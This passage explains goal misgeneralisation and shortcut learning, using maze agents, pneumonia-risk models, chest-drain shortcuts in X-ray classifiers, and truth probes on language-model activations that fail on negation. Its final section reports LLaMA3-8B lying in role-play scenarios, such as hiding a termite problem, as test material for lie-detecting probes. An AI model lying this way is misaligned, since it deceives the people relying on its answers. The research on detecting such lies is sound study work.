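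Shah and colleagues built a game in which the agent's own success brings about that change. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, and when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters have gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, agents often destroyed all the monsters, but this one went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced mazes without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

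The short training contained evidence against the proxy, since the agent sometimes gained a point for eating an apple and never gained one for picking up a shield. But an agent that favoured shields would still have scored well in the first 25 steps, which Shah and colleagues say is enough to make misgeneralisation possible. The agent collected more shields than the fully trained one, but fewer than it would have if it had always put shields first.

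Another of their games has no separate test. An agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. At first, the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping increased its reward, whether the goal was to "chop as fast as possible" or "chop sustainably". Once it became competent, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned restraint. In versions where trees could not grow back once all were gone, it wiped them out permanently. Scarcity was the unvaried dimension, because the agent was at first too clumsy to run short of trees.

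These games provide little evidence of how common the problem is, because researchers set most of them up to produce it. The original maze game, for example, puts the cheese in random places, but Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the corner. The sphere-visiting agent is better evidence that the problem can arise without being set up, because Shah and colleagues found its behaviour in a system another team had built, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

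### Yellow gems and red lines

The CoinRun and cheese maze experiments compared an object's position with its appearance. Langosco and colleagues also compared two aspects of appearance, colour and shape, by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line. They placed the line randomly in each maze so that the agent could not rely on its position. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead. In cases where the agent did not have to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

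The rewarded object in training was always both yellow and a line, so training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. Choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why the agent chose by colour.

They first noticed a flaw in the test. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels across to 64 before the agent receives it, which made lines vanish about 50% of the time but gems only about 20% of the time. If the two objects vanished independently, and an agent with no preference picked at random whenever it could see both or neither, it would have picked the gem about 65% of the time. So the flaw could explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

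Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler maze that avoided this flaw and cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. The first agent they trained in it still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They went on to train 100 agents the same way, changing only the random seed, which also set the training levels. They tested each agent on 1,000 mazes and recorded which object it reached first. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference, though they still reached one object or the other efficiently.

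The agents' preferences varied more when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one. Many now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. If the agents had simply learned "go to yellow things", the colour of the line should hardly have mattered.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the game encodes colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so a network can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one, and training rewards both methods equally. A network that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line but can detect a yellow gem, so it goes to the gem. A network that relies on the green grid can detect both, and the line also has the familiar shape.

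To check this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, because the original backgrounds weren't spread evenly over the three grids. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each, and many had no strong preference. An agent that relies on the green grid should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. The two preferences tended to occur together, but one accounted for only 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

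So the proxy in the original test may not have been "yellow" in any sense a person would recognise. A designer might think to test yellow against red, but would be less likely to test brightness in one grid against brightness in another. The seed partly determined which grid an agent relied on, so retraining the same system with a different seed could change its goal without changing its training score.

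Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trains a large model once can't tell whether its behaviour is typical of the training procedure or a one-in-500 accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek caution that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about shape, and expect more complex agents to show real preferences between colour and shape.

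### Goals left over from earlier training

Shape usually had more influence than colour in a later set of experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also studied maze agents, but they asked how earlier training affects what an agent learns later. They trained 12 agents, each to reach a different object, with one object for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy to reach one of eight second goals, producing 96 more agents.

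Brown and Young tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained to reach. The agents chose fairly consistently, even though they had never had to choose between two objects before. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score based on three quarters of the agent's results. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

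Crosses influenced the agents' choices most and black influenced them least, probably because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained to reach a red cross preferred crosses much more than red things, but one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young point out that earlier work had found a bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the kind of image-processing network they used. But the agents in the yellow-gem test were also convolutional networks, so the type of network can't fully explain the results. The objects and images also differed, and the two sets of results don't establish a general rule about colour and shape.

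Earlier goals often survived later training. After learning to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal also interfered with the second. An agent that learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

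Brown and Young explain these effects with a small mathematical model. In a simplified version, each feature has a value that starts at 0, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises the values of its two features by equal amounts until the object's value reaches a target, which can be set at 1. Training on a red cross therefore gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to crosses. If the agent has already trained on a red diamond, red starts at 0.5, so the red cross is already worth 0.5. Only another 0.5 is needed, and red and crosses get half of it each. The results are as follows:

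| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If blue is worth 0, the agent in the third row values a blue diamond at 0.5 and a blue cross at 0.25. It would favour the diamond, although its most recent training rewarded it for reaching a cross. Reversing the order of training reverses the preference. In the experiments, order had strong effects when the two goals shared a feature, but not when they had nothing in common. The simplified model gives the same result because two goals without a common feature don't affect each other's values.

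In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable constants to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. Given only an agent's training history, the model correctly predicted its preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. On a version of the test that excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object, the figure was 79.03%. The error was only slightly larger for agents not used in the fitting.

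A version of the model that used only the last goal scored 77.28% on the first test, so the earlier goal clearly matters. But a version that used both goals and ignored their order scored 87.10%, almost as high as the full model. The order can greatly change a particular agent's preferences, but it explains little of the variation across all agents.

Each agent was trained with only one random seed. Given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any single agent's preferences are weak evidence, though averages over many agents are more reliable. The experiments also covered only one kind of network and at most two stages of training. Still, they suggest that to learn which proxy a system has picked up, a designer should look at everything it has trained on, including goals its developers have since replaced.

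### A policy that people can read

Researchers had to infer the proxies in all these networks from how the agents behaved. Some other kinds of policy are easier to inspect. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move. The agent had to cross a small grid to a goal without stepping in lava. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. Each question was whether a certain object was on a certain square of the 3-by-3 area the agent could observe.

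The agent solved the training grid consistently, but the tree showed that it had learned to keep an empty space on its left and avoid stepping into lava, not to look for the goal. Keeping a space on its left in practice made it follow the wall, which led to the goal on that grid. Marton could therefore predict that the agent would fail if the layout changed, and it got stuck when the goal and the lava moved. Neural-network policies failed in the same way, but nobody could have worked out why from their weights.

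Marton calls this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck is closer to a capability failure, like the sphere-visiting agent whose view Shah and colleagues flipped. The designers of this grid, too, built it to test for misgeneralisation, but the tree made the fault visible without a test.

After retraining with the goal and lava in random positions, the agent solved the changed grids, and its new tree contained rules for recognising the goal and walking into it. This kind of inspection depends on a tree small enough to read and on inputs that people can name, such as "lava ahead". An equally small tree that tested individual pixels would be much harder to interpret.

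## Two medical classifiers: pneumonia risk and collapsed lungs

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were developing programs to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. One program produced readable rules, so the researchers could see it had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the patients in the records, but a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of it would have put them in great danger.

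### Fourteen thousand hospital patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 features that seemed relevant to survival, including age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The label recorded whether the patient died in hospital within 60 days. The researchers trained eight kinds of model, including a neural network, a rule learner and logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight. They used 9,847 of the patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing.

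A hospital would use such a model to identify the patients at lowest risk, so the researchers checked how many of those patients had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients that each model ranked safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, made the rule learner more cautious by increasing the penalty for classifying a patient who died as "low risk". The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of "low risk" patients to die. When this penalty was 30 times the penalty for the opposite mistake, the rules classified 1,521 test patients as "low risk", of whom 15 had died.

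A penalty like this couldn't protect asthmatics because it applies only to patients who died, and most of the asthmatics in the records had survived. A large loss could make the crate sorter cautious because its training data then included living things labelled "leave".

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how the asthma rule came about. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. None of the 46 features recorded who had been in intensive care. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

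The pattern is well supported, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same 14,199 records. The explanation is plausible but less certain, because they don't report how many asthmatics went to intensive care or how the others fared. However, Caruana had worked on the original project, so he knew the data and the clinicians.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of its datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The team still judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. They knew several ways to correct how a network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually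 intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia safer. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight for asthma and change it.

### Right about the records, wrong for the decision

The models predicted how likely a patient was to die given the care that similar patients had received. A doctor deciding whether to admit somebody needs to know how likely that person is to die at home. If x stands for the patient's features and t for a treatment, the two are related by

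P(death | x) = Σ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t),

where the sum runs over all the treatments. The first factor on the right describes what doctors usually do with such patients, and the second describes how patients fare under each treatment. A model trained on x alone learns only the total. The total stays correct for new patients as long as doctors keep making the same choices. If the model's predictions start to change those choices, the total changes too, even if the disease and the treatments stay the same.

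Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. All the asthmatics go to intensive care, and 50 of them (5%) die. The other 9,000 patients go to ordinary wards, and 990 of them (11%) die. A model trained on these records correctly learns both percentages. If the hospital changes nothing the following year, about 5% of that year's asthmatics will die, and the model will pass any test on the new records.

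The hospital then starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 7%, which means all the asthmatics. If 25% of asthmatics die without hospital care, 250 of the next 1,000 will die instead of 50. If the hospital retrains the model on that year's records alone, the model will learn that asthma is very dangerous. The hospital will send asthmatics to intensive care again, and the next retraining will make asthma look safe once more.

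The same model could still be useful to somebody who only wants a forecast. In the slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called it a good model for health insurers but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

The original researchers, Cooper and colleagues, knew that their records covered only hospital patients and so contained no evidence about anyone's risk at home. They therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The asthma pattern is a case where this assumption fails. A trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would have provided the missing evidence, but the researchers considered it unethical because some severely ill people would have ended up at home.

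A second dataset included patients treated outside hospital. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on 1,601 of its patients and tested them on 686 others. A neural network again did best. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. An asthmatic whom intensive care had saved from respiratory failure would count as a bad outcome. This should weaken the asthma pattern, although the researchers chose the broader label because doctors consider more than the risk of death. Including home patients didn't fully solve the original problem, because doctors had decided who could go home and probably chose people who looked less ill.

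### Taking asthma out of the model

In their 2015 study, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 records, with the same split into training and test patients. The model adds up separate terms, most of which depend on a single feature, to get a risk score, then converts the score into a probability. A doctor can view each term as a graph. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods they compared, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy.

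The graphs showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, and the researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana said that the 1990s neural network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed at the time because the rule learner had no rules about them. A readable model can therefore reveal a problem in the data without showing everything that a different model learned from them.

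The model had also learned from doctors' choices about testing. The records stored both missing and normal test results as zero. For blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, a zero lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. That prediction would become less reliable if the hospital began testing everyone.

An engineer can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues also mention removing the asthma feature and retraining, but this may not help if other features carry the same information. They point out that retraining without a feature can change the remaining graphs because the features are correlated.

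Suppose that in the invented hospital, 800 of the 1,000 asthmatics wheeze, as do 200 of the other 9,000 patients, and that wheezing itself has no effect on survival. If the model has the asthma feature, it learns to ignore wheezing. Without that feature, it can only separate patients by whether they wheeze. Of the 1,000 wheezers, 40 asthmatics and 22 others died, so their predicted risk is 6.2%, compared with 10.9% for patients who don't wheeze. The hospital therefore still sends 800 asthmatics home, where 200 of them die instead of 40.

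Caruana and colleagues mention several other repairs. These are the risks that each would predict in the invented hospital:

| Repair | Asthma, wheezing | Asthma, no wheezing | No asthma, wheezing | No asthma, no wheezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| Remove the asthma feature and retrain | 6.2% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Set the asthma term to zero without retraining | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% | about 10% |
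| Retrain without any asthmatics | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Relabel every asthmatic as having died | 100% | 100% | 11% | 11% |

The last three repairs keep asthmatics in hospital, but none of them makes the classifier predict the 25% risk at home. The records don't contain that figure, so the repair has to come from medical knowledge.

If wheezing were the only substitute feature, a doctor reading the model would probably notice that it seemed to protect people. The doctor would be much less likely to notice if the same information were spread over hundreds of features. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 features to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. In that model, 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year lowered the predicted risk, because many of the patients who came so often were receiving regular dialysis. A hospital that cut their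 visits because of the low prediction would repeat the asthma mistake.

### A drain in the picture

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible in later X-rays. A classifier can learn to use the drain as a proxy for the collapsed lung. Rulers in some photographs of skin lesions and marks that identify a particular hospital on an X-ray can become proxies in the same way.

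In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) it had missed had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then checked every test image labelled with pneumothorax for a drain.

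The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with drains but only 0.77 for those without. Its positive predictive value, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, was 0.90 with drains and 0.60 without. The network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while one that already has a drain is usually harmless.

The overall AUC of 0.87 hid this gap because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. If both groups are compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC is their average weighted by size, or 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.906. The reported 0.87 is a little lower, so the published figures don't combine in exactly this way, but the calculation shows how little the smaller group affects the average. Even if the network had guessed at random on every collapsed lung without a drain, the average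 would still have been 0.85. The average is therefore no guide for a hospital looking for untreated patients, because none of them will have a drain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem *hidden stratification*, in which a category contains unlabelled subgroups. A classifier can do badly on such subgroups without relying on a proxy. One classifier for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90% of the subtle ones, which is better described as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralisation. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a classifier's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, partly because the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal.

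Something similar could explain part of the drain result, since a collapsed lung that needs a drain may be larger and easier to see. But there is other evidence that drains matter. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues automatically grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal representation of them, 84% of images in a group with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in a group with many. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers for collapsed lungs performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once both sexes had the same proportion of drains.

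Drains are also easy for a network to detect. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a drain detector that an AI coding agent designed. Training it took 30 minutes on one graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and classified 97.1% of the images correctly.

### The gap in recent models

The 2019 scores come from a single, older network, but researchers have found the same gap in much newer ones. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared several foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and later adapted to particular tasks. It analysed small collapsed lungs separately, which makes size a less likely explanation for any gap. Most of the models classified these images well when there was a chest tube. Without one, none did better than random guessing when the researchers left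 the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. The models were also poor at outlining the collapsed area, with or without a tube, which suggests that they classified the images with tubes correctly without finding the collapsed lung.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) still gives the chest drain as a typical example of a shortcut in X-ray classification. It also cites earlier work that tested classifiers on four large X-ray collections and found that their failures came more from the data than from the design of the network. A newer network is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if it is trained on the same images and labels.

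Researchers often can't measure the gap directly because the large collections don't record which images contain drains. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) had drain labels only for images with a collapsed lung, so the researchers had to train another network to label the rest. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) also used a trained drain detector for one of its two collections. It used only the detector's most confident predictions to build a training set in which 75% of the collapsed lungs had drains and most of the other images did not. A classifier could do fairly well on such a set by detecting only drains.

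Removing the drain from the image may not be enough if a system also reads a patient's notes. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) looked at which words in clinical text best predicted chest X-ray labels. For pneumothorax, the top ten included "tube" and "pigtail", a type of drain. A system could rely on those words instead of the drain in the image, just as wheezing replaced asthma.

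Other recent studies show that averages still hide important failures in subgroups, but they don't show that a proxy caused those failures. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models that process both images and text can have good average accuracy but fail on particular diagnoses. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found that classifiers were more likely to miss abnormalities that distorted the structure of the breast, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

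Hospitals usually look for such failures by comparing groups identified in their records, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these comparisons can't reveal a subgroup defined by something in the image that nobody recorded.

### What was missing in each case

In the pneumonia records, the missing dimension was the care each patient received. No extra test at admission could have measured it, because the care hadn't happened yet. A model could take the planned treatment as an input, but it would then need records of similar patients who had received each treatment. Doctors had good reason not to send severely ill patients home, so there would be few records of that choice.

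In the X-rays, the missing dimension was whether the patient had already been treated. The training images included both treated and untreated patients, and the drain showed which were which, but both groups were labelled "pneumothorax", so treatment was an unscored dimension. Engineers can fix this with the images they already have by labelling the drains, reporting results for treated and untreated patients separately, and giving untreated patients more weight in training.

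Leaving a dimension unscored is normally a specification error, but here the label for each image can be correct. If the classifier misses an untreated collapsed lung, the score function counts that as a mistake, but gives it no more weight than missing a treated one, and the test set had four times as many treated ones. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* notes that some images taken after treatment also have positive labels. If the lung has already re-expanded in such an image, the drain may be the only visible reason to answer "pneumothorax", in which case training directly rewards the classifier for detecting drains.

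Whether the pneumonia model had a specification error depends on its intended task. If the task was to predict deaths under usual care, the labels were correct and the model did well. But the project was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, and it used survival in hospital as a proxy for that, much as another programme predicted patients' health costs as a proxy for their health needs. For that purpose, the labels were wrong for asthmatics who survived only because of intensive care.

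The X-ray classifier is closer to goal misgeneralisation, at least if a hospital uses it on patients who haven't been treated yet. Even so, the 2019 network learned to detect more than drains, because its AUC of 0.77 without drains is well above chance. The foundation models come closer to detecting only drains, since in the simpler of the two tests they could not recognise small collapsed lungs at all without a drain.

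## Detectors of true statements that fail on negation

Researchers have trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the thousands of numbers a language model produces for each piece of text it processes. Such a classifier could flag false statements in a model's output, including ones that contradict information the model has. Some early versions did well on topics absent from their training data but worse than chance on sentences containing "not".

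### Reading truth from a model's activations

A large language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every word or word fragment. To represent a whole statement, researchers usually take the list from the end of it, because by then the model has processed all of the statement. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so each statement is a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

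A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where h is the list of activations, μ is the average list over the training statements, w is a list of weights, and σ is the S-shaped function that turned the crate sorter's score into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space, and the probe answers "true" for points that lie far enough along it. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Alain and Bengio introduced the method to study image classifiers, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026).

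Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied a similar method to truth. They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is false in order to predict what comes next. For example, someone who writes "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that this is an old misconception.

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their probe was a small neural network, so it wasn't linear. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Reading the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy for the language model OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b. OPT-6.7b was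 only about 54% accurate when it was shown a few labelled examples and then asked directly.

Testing on a new topic rules out a probe that has merely learned facts about cities. But nearly all the statements on every topic were affirmative, so the test couldn't detect a probe that depended on statements being affirmative.

### Worse than chance on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for the larger LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. They used three of the model's last layers and kept the best of ten probes for each dataset and layer. The accuracies were:

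| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on negated company statements | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated company statements | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated company statements, after training on negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

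When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results on negated statements were below chance. Probes that ignored "not" completely would have scored about 18% on negated facts, because they would have been wrong about a negated fact whenever they were right about the original. Probes that called every negated statement false would have scored about 50%. The results for facts lie between these figures, so the probes tended to get negated facts backwards, but not consistently.

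Azaria and Mitchell's own examples included two negated sentences, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and their probe correctly gave both a low probability of being true. But a probe that rejected every sentence containing a negation would also have classified them correctly.

The third row of the table is more surprising, because those probes had trained on the affirmative version of each test statement and on 550 negations about companies, yet did only slightly better than chance. This may be because negations made up only about 3% of the training statements. However, randomising just 2% of CoinRun levels helped much more, so the small share alone may not explain the result.

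Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no truth labels. Burns and colleagues' *contrast-consistent search* takes pairs made of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p and q that add up to 1 and aren't both near a half. It minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

A perfect truth detector gets a penalty of 0, but so does a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one. In the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, so they were mostly detecting "not". Their accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had included a step that rescales the two groups to hide this difference, but it didn't work on these statements. Polarity, meaning whether a statement is affirmative or negated, varied in this training, but the score function didn't measure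 truth, which makes truth an unscored dimension.

### Two directions that agree until a "not" appears

Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is the first multiplied by polarity, which is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

| Statement | Truth | Truth × polarity |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
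| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of statement, the rules "answer 'true' when the first number is positive" and "answer 'true' when the second number is positive" fit the data equally well. On negated statements, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong.

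Ordinary training would produce a probe that adds the two numbers together, rather than one that follows either rule. The numbers are equal for every training statement, so two weights that start at zero receive equal updates, as the crate sorter's constant and sensor weight did. On negated statements the numbers cancel, so the probe's score is 0 and gives no basis for an answer.

In a real model, the two activations may vary by different amounts. Suppose the first is ±G and the second ±Q. Training then gives them weights proportional to G and Q, so the score of a true negated statement is proportional to G² − Q². If Q is larger than G, the score is negative and the probe classifies the true statement as false. For example, G = 1 and Q = 2 gives 1 − 4 = −3. If G is larger, the probe classifies negated statements correctly even though it was trained on none.

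Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found this kind of structure in real models. They approximated the activations for a statement as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for true and −1 for false, and p is the polarity. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for all statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but runs the opposite way for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues chose the two directions that made the formula fit the activations of LLaMA3-8B most closely, leaving one topic out each time for testing.

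On the held-out topics, t_G had an AUC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P had an AUC close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Training on affirmative statements alone gave a mixture of the two directions, as in the small example. Models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA2 families showed similar structure.

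The balance between the directions depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth at layer 7, and the general direction for about 0.1. In the small example's terms, Q² is larger than G², so an affirmative-only probe should reverse on negations. Probes from layers 4 to 10 did reverse, with AUCs near 0. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, the two shares were about equal. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and affirmative-only probes handled negations well. Poulis and colleagues therefore consider the two-direction structure a stage in the model's processing.

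From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements, so a developer running an ordinary test could not have told which layers gave reversed answers. The pattern doesn't account for Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, since they used late layers. They also used an older model, more varied statements and a nonlinear probe, and any of these might explain the difference.

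The second direction could also represent association rather than grammar. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that early layers may represent a "close association", such as that between Beijing and China. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both name a closely associated pair, so they would have the same value in the second column of the table. In LLaMA-2-13B, they found that the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for negated city statements in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

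The same reversal can happen without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared these results with a classifier that used only the wording. When trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", the classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to label statements with a big first number as true. The two published accuracies for real probes on this test were 0.07 and 0.55.

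### What adding negations repairs

Polarity is an unvaried dimension here because it was nearly constant in Azaria and Mitchell's training statements. The activations do carry it, as the probes that detected "not" showed. The labels were mostly correct, and a different set of weights would separate true from false negations, so the failure can count as goal misgeneralisation under both definitions, although the earlier doubts about whether a classifier has a goal still apply. Engineers can fix the failure with new training statements, without a new source of information.

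In the two-number example, suppose half of the training statements are negated. All of the statements raise the weight on the first number, but the negated ones lower the weight on the second number as much as the affirmative ones raise it, so the probe uses only the first number.

Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to training improved probes' average accuracy on other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to training on "larger than" statements also improved accuracy on unrelated topics. This suggests that training on statements paired with their opposites can weaken a probe's reliance on several proxies, including some that don't reverse when "not" is added.

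Bürger and colleagues trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. They also devised a classifier that learns t_G first and then adjusts for polarity. It averaged 93.9% accuracy on unseen topics, but an ordinary linear probe trained on the same statements averaged 94.6%, so most of the improvement probably came from balancing the data.

Their classifier had a clearer advantage on lies that LLaMA3-8B told while playing roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. It scored 93.8% on 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers, compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. On 18 ambiguous lies it scored only 59%.

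These role-play tests also did not fully separate lying from having an incentive to lie. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and mostly told the truth otherwise, so a classifier that detected the incentive would have done almost as well as one that detected the lie. Bürger and colleagues tested their classifier on the honest answers the model gave despite an incentive to lie, and it averaged 82%. But there were only six such answers, and the researchers advise caution about the result.

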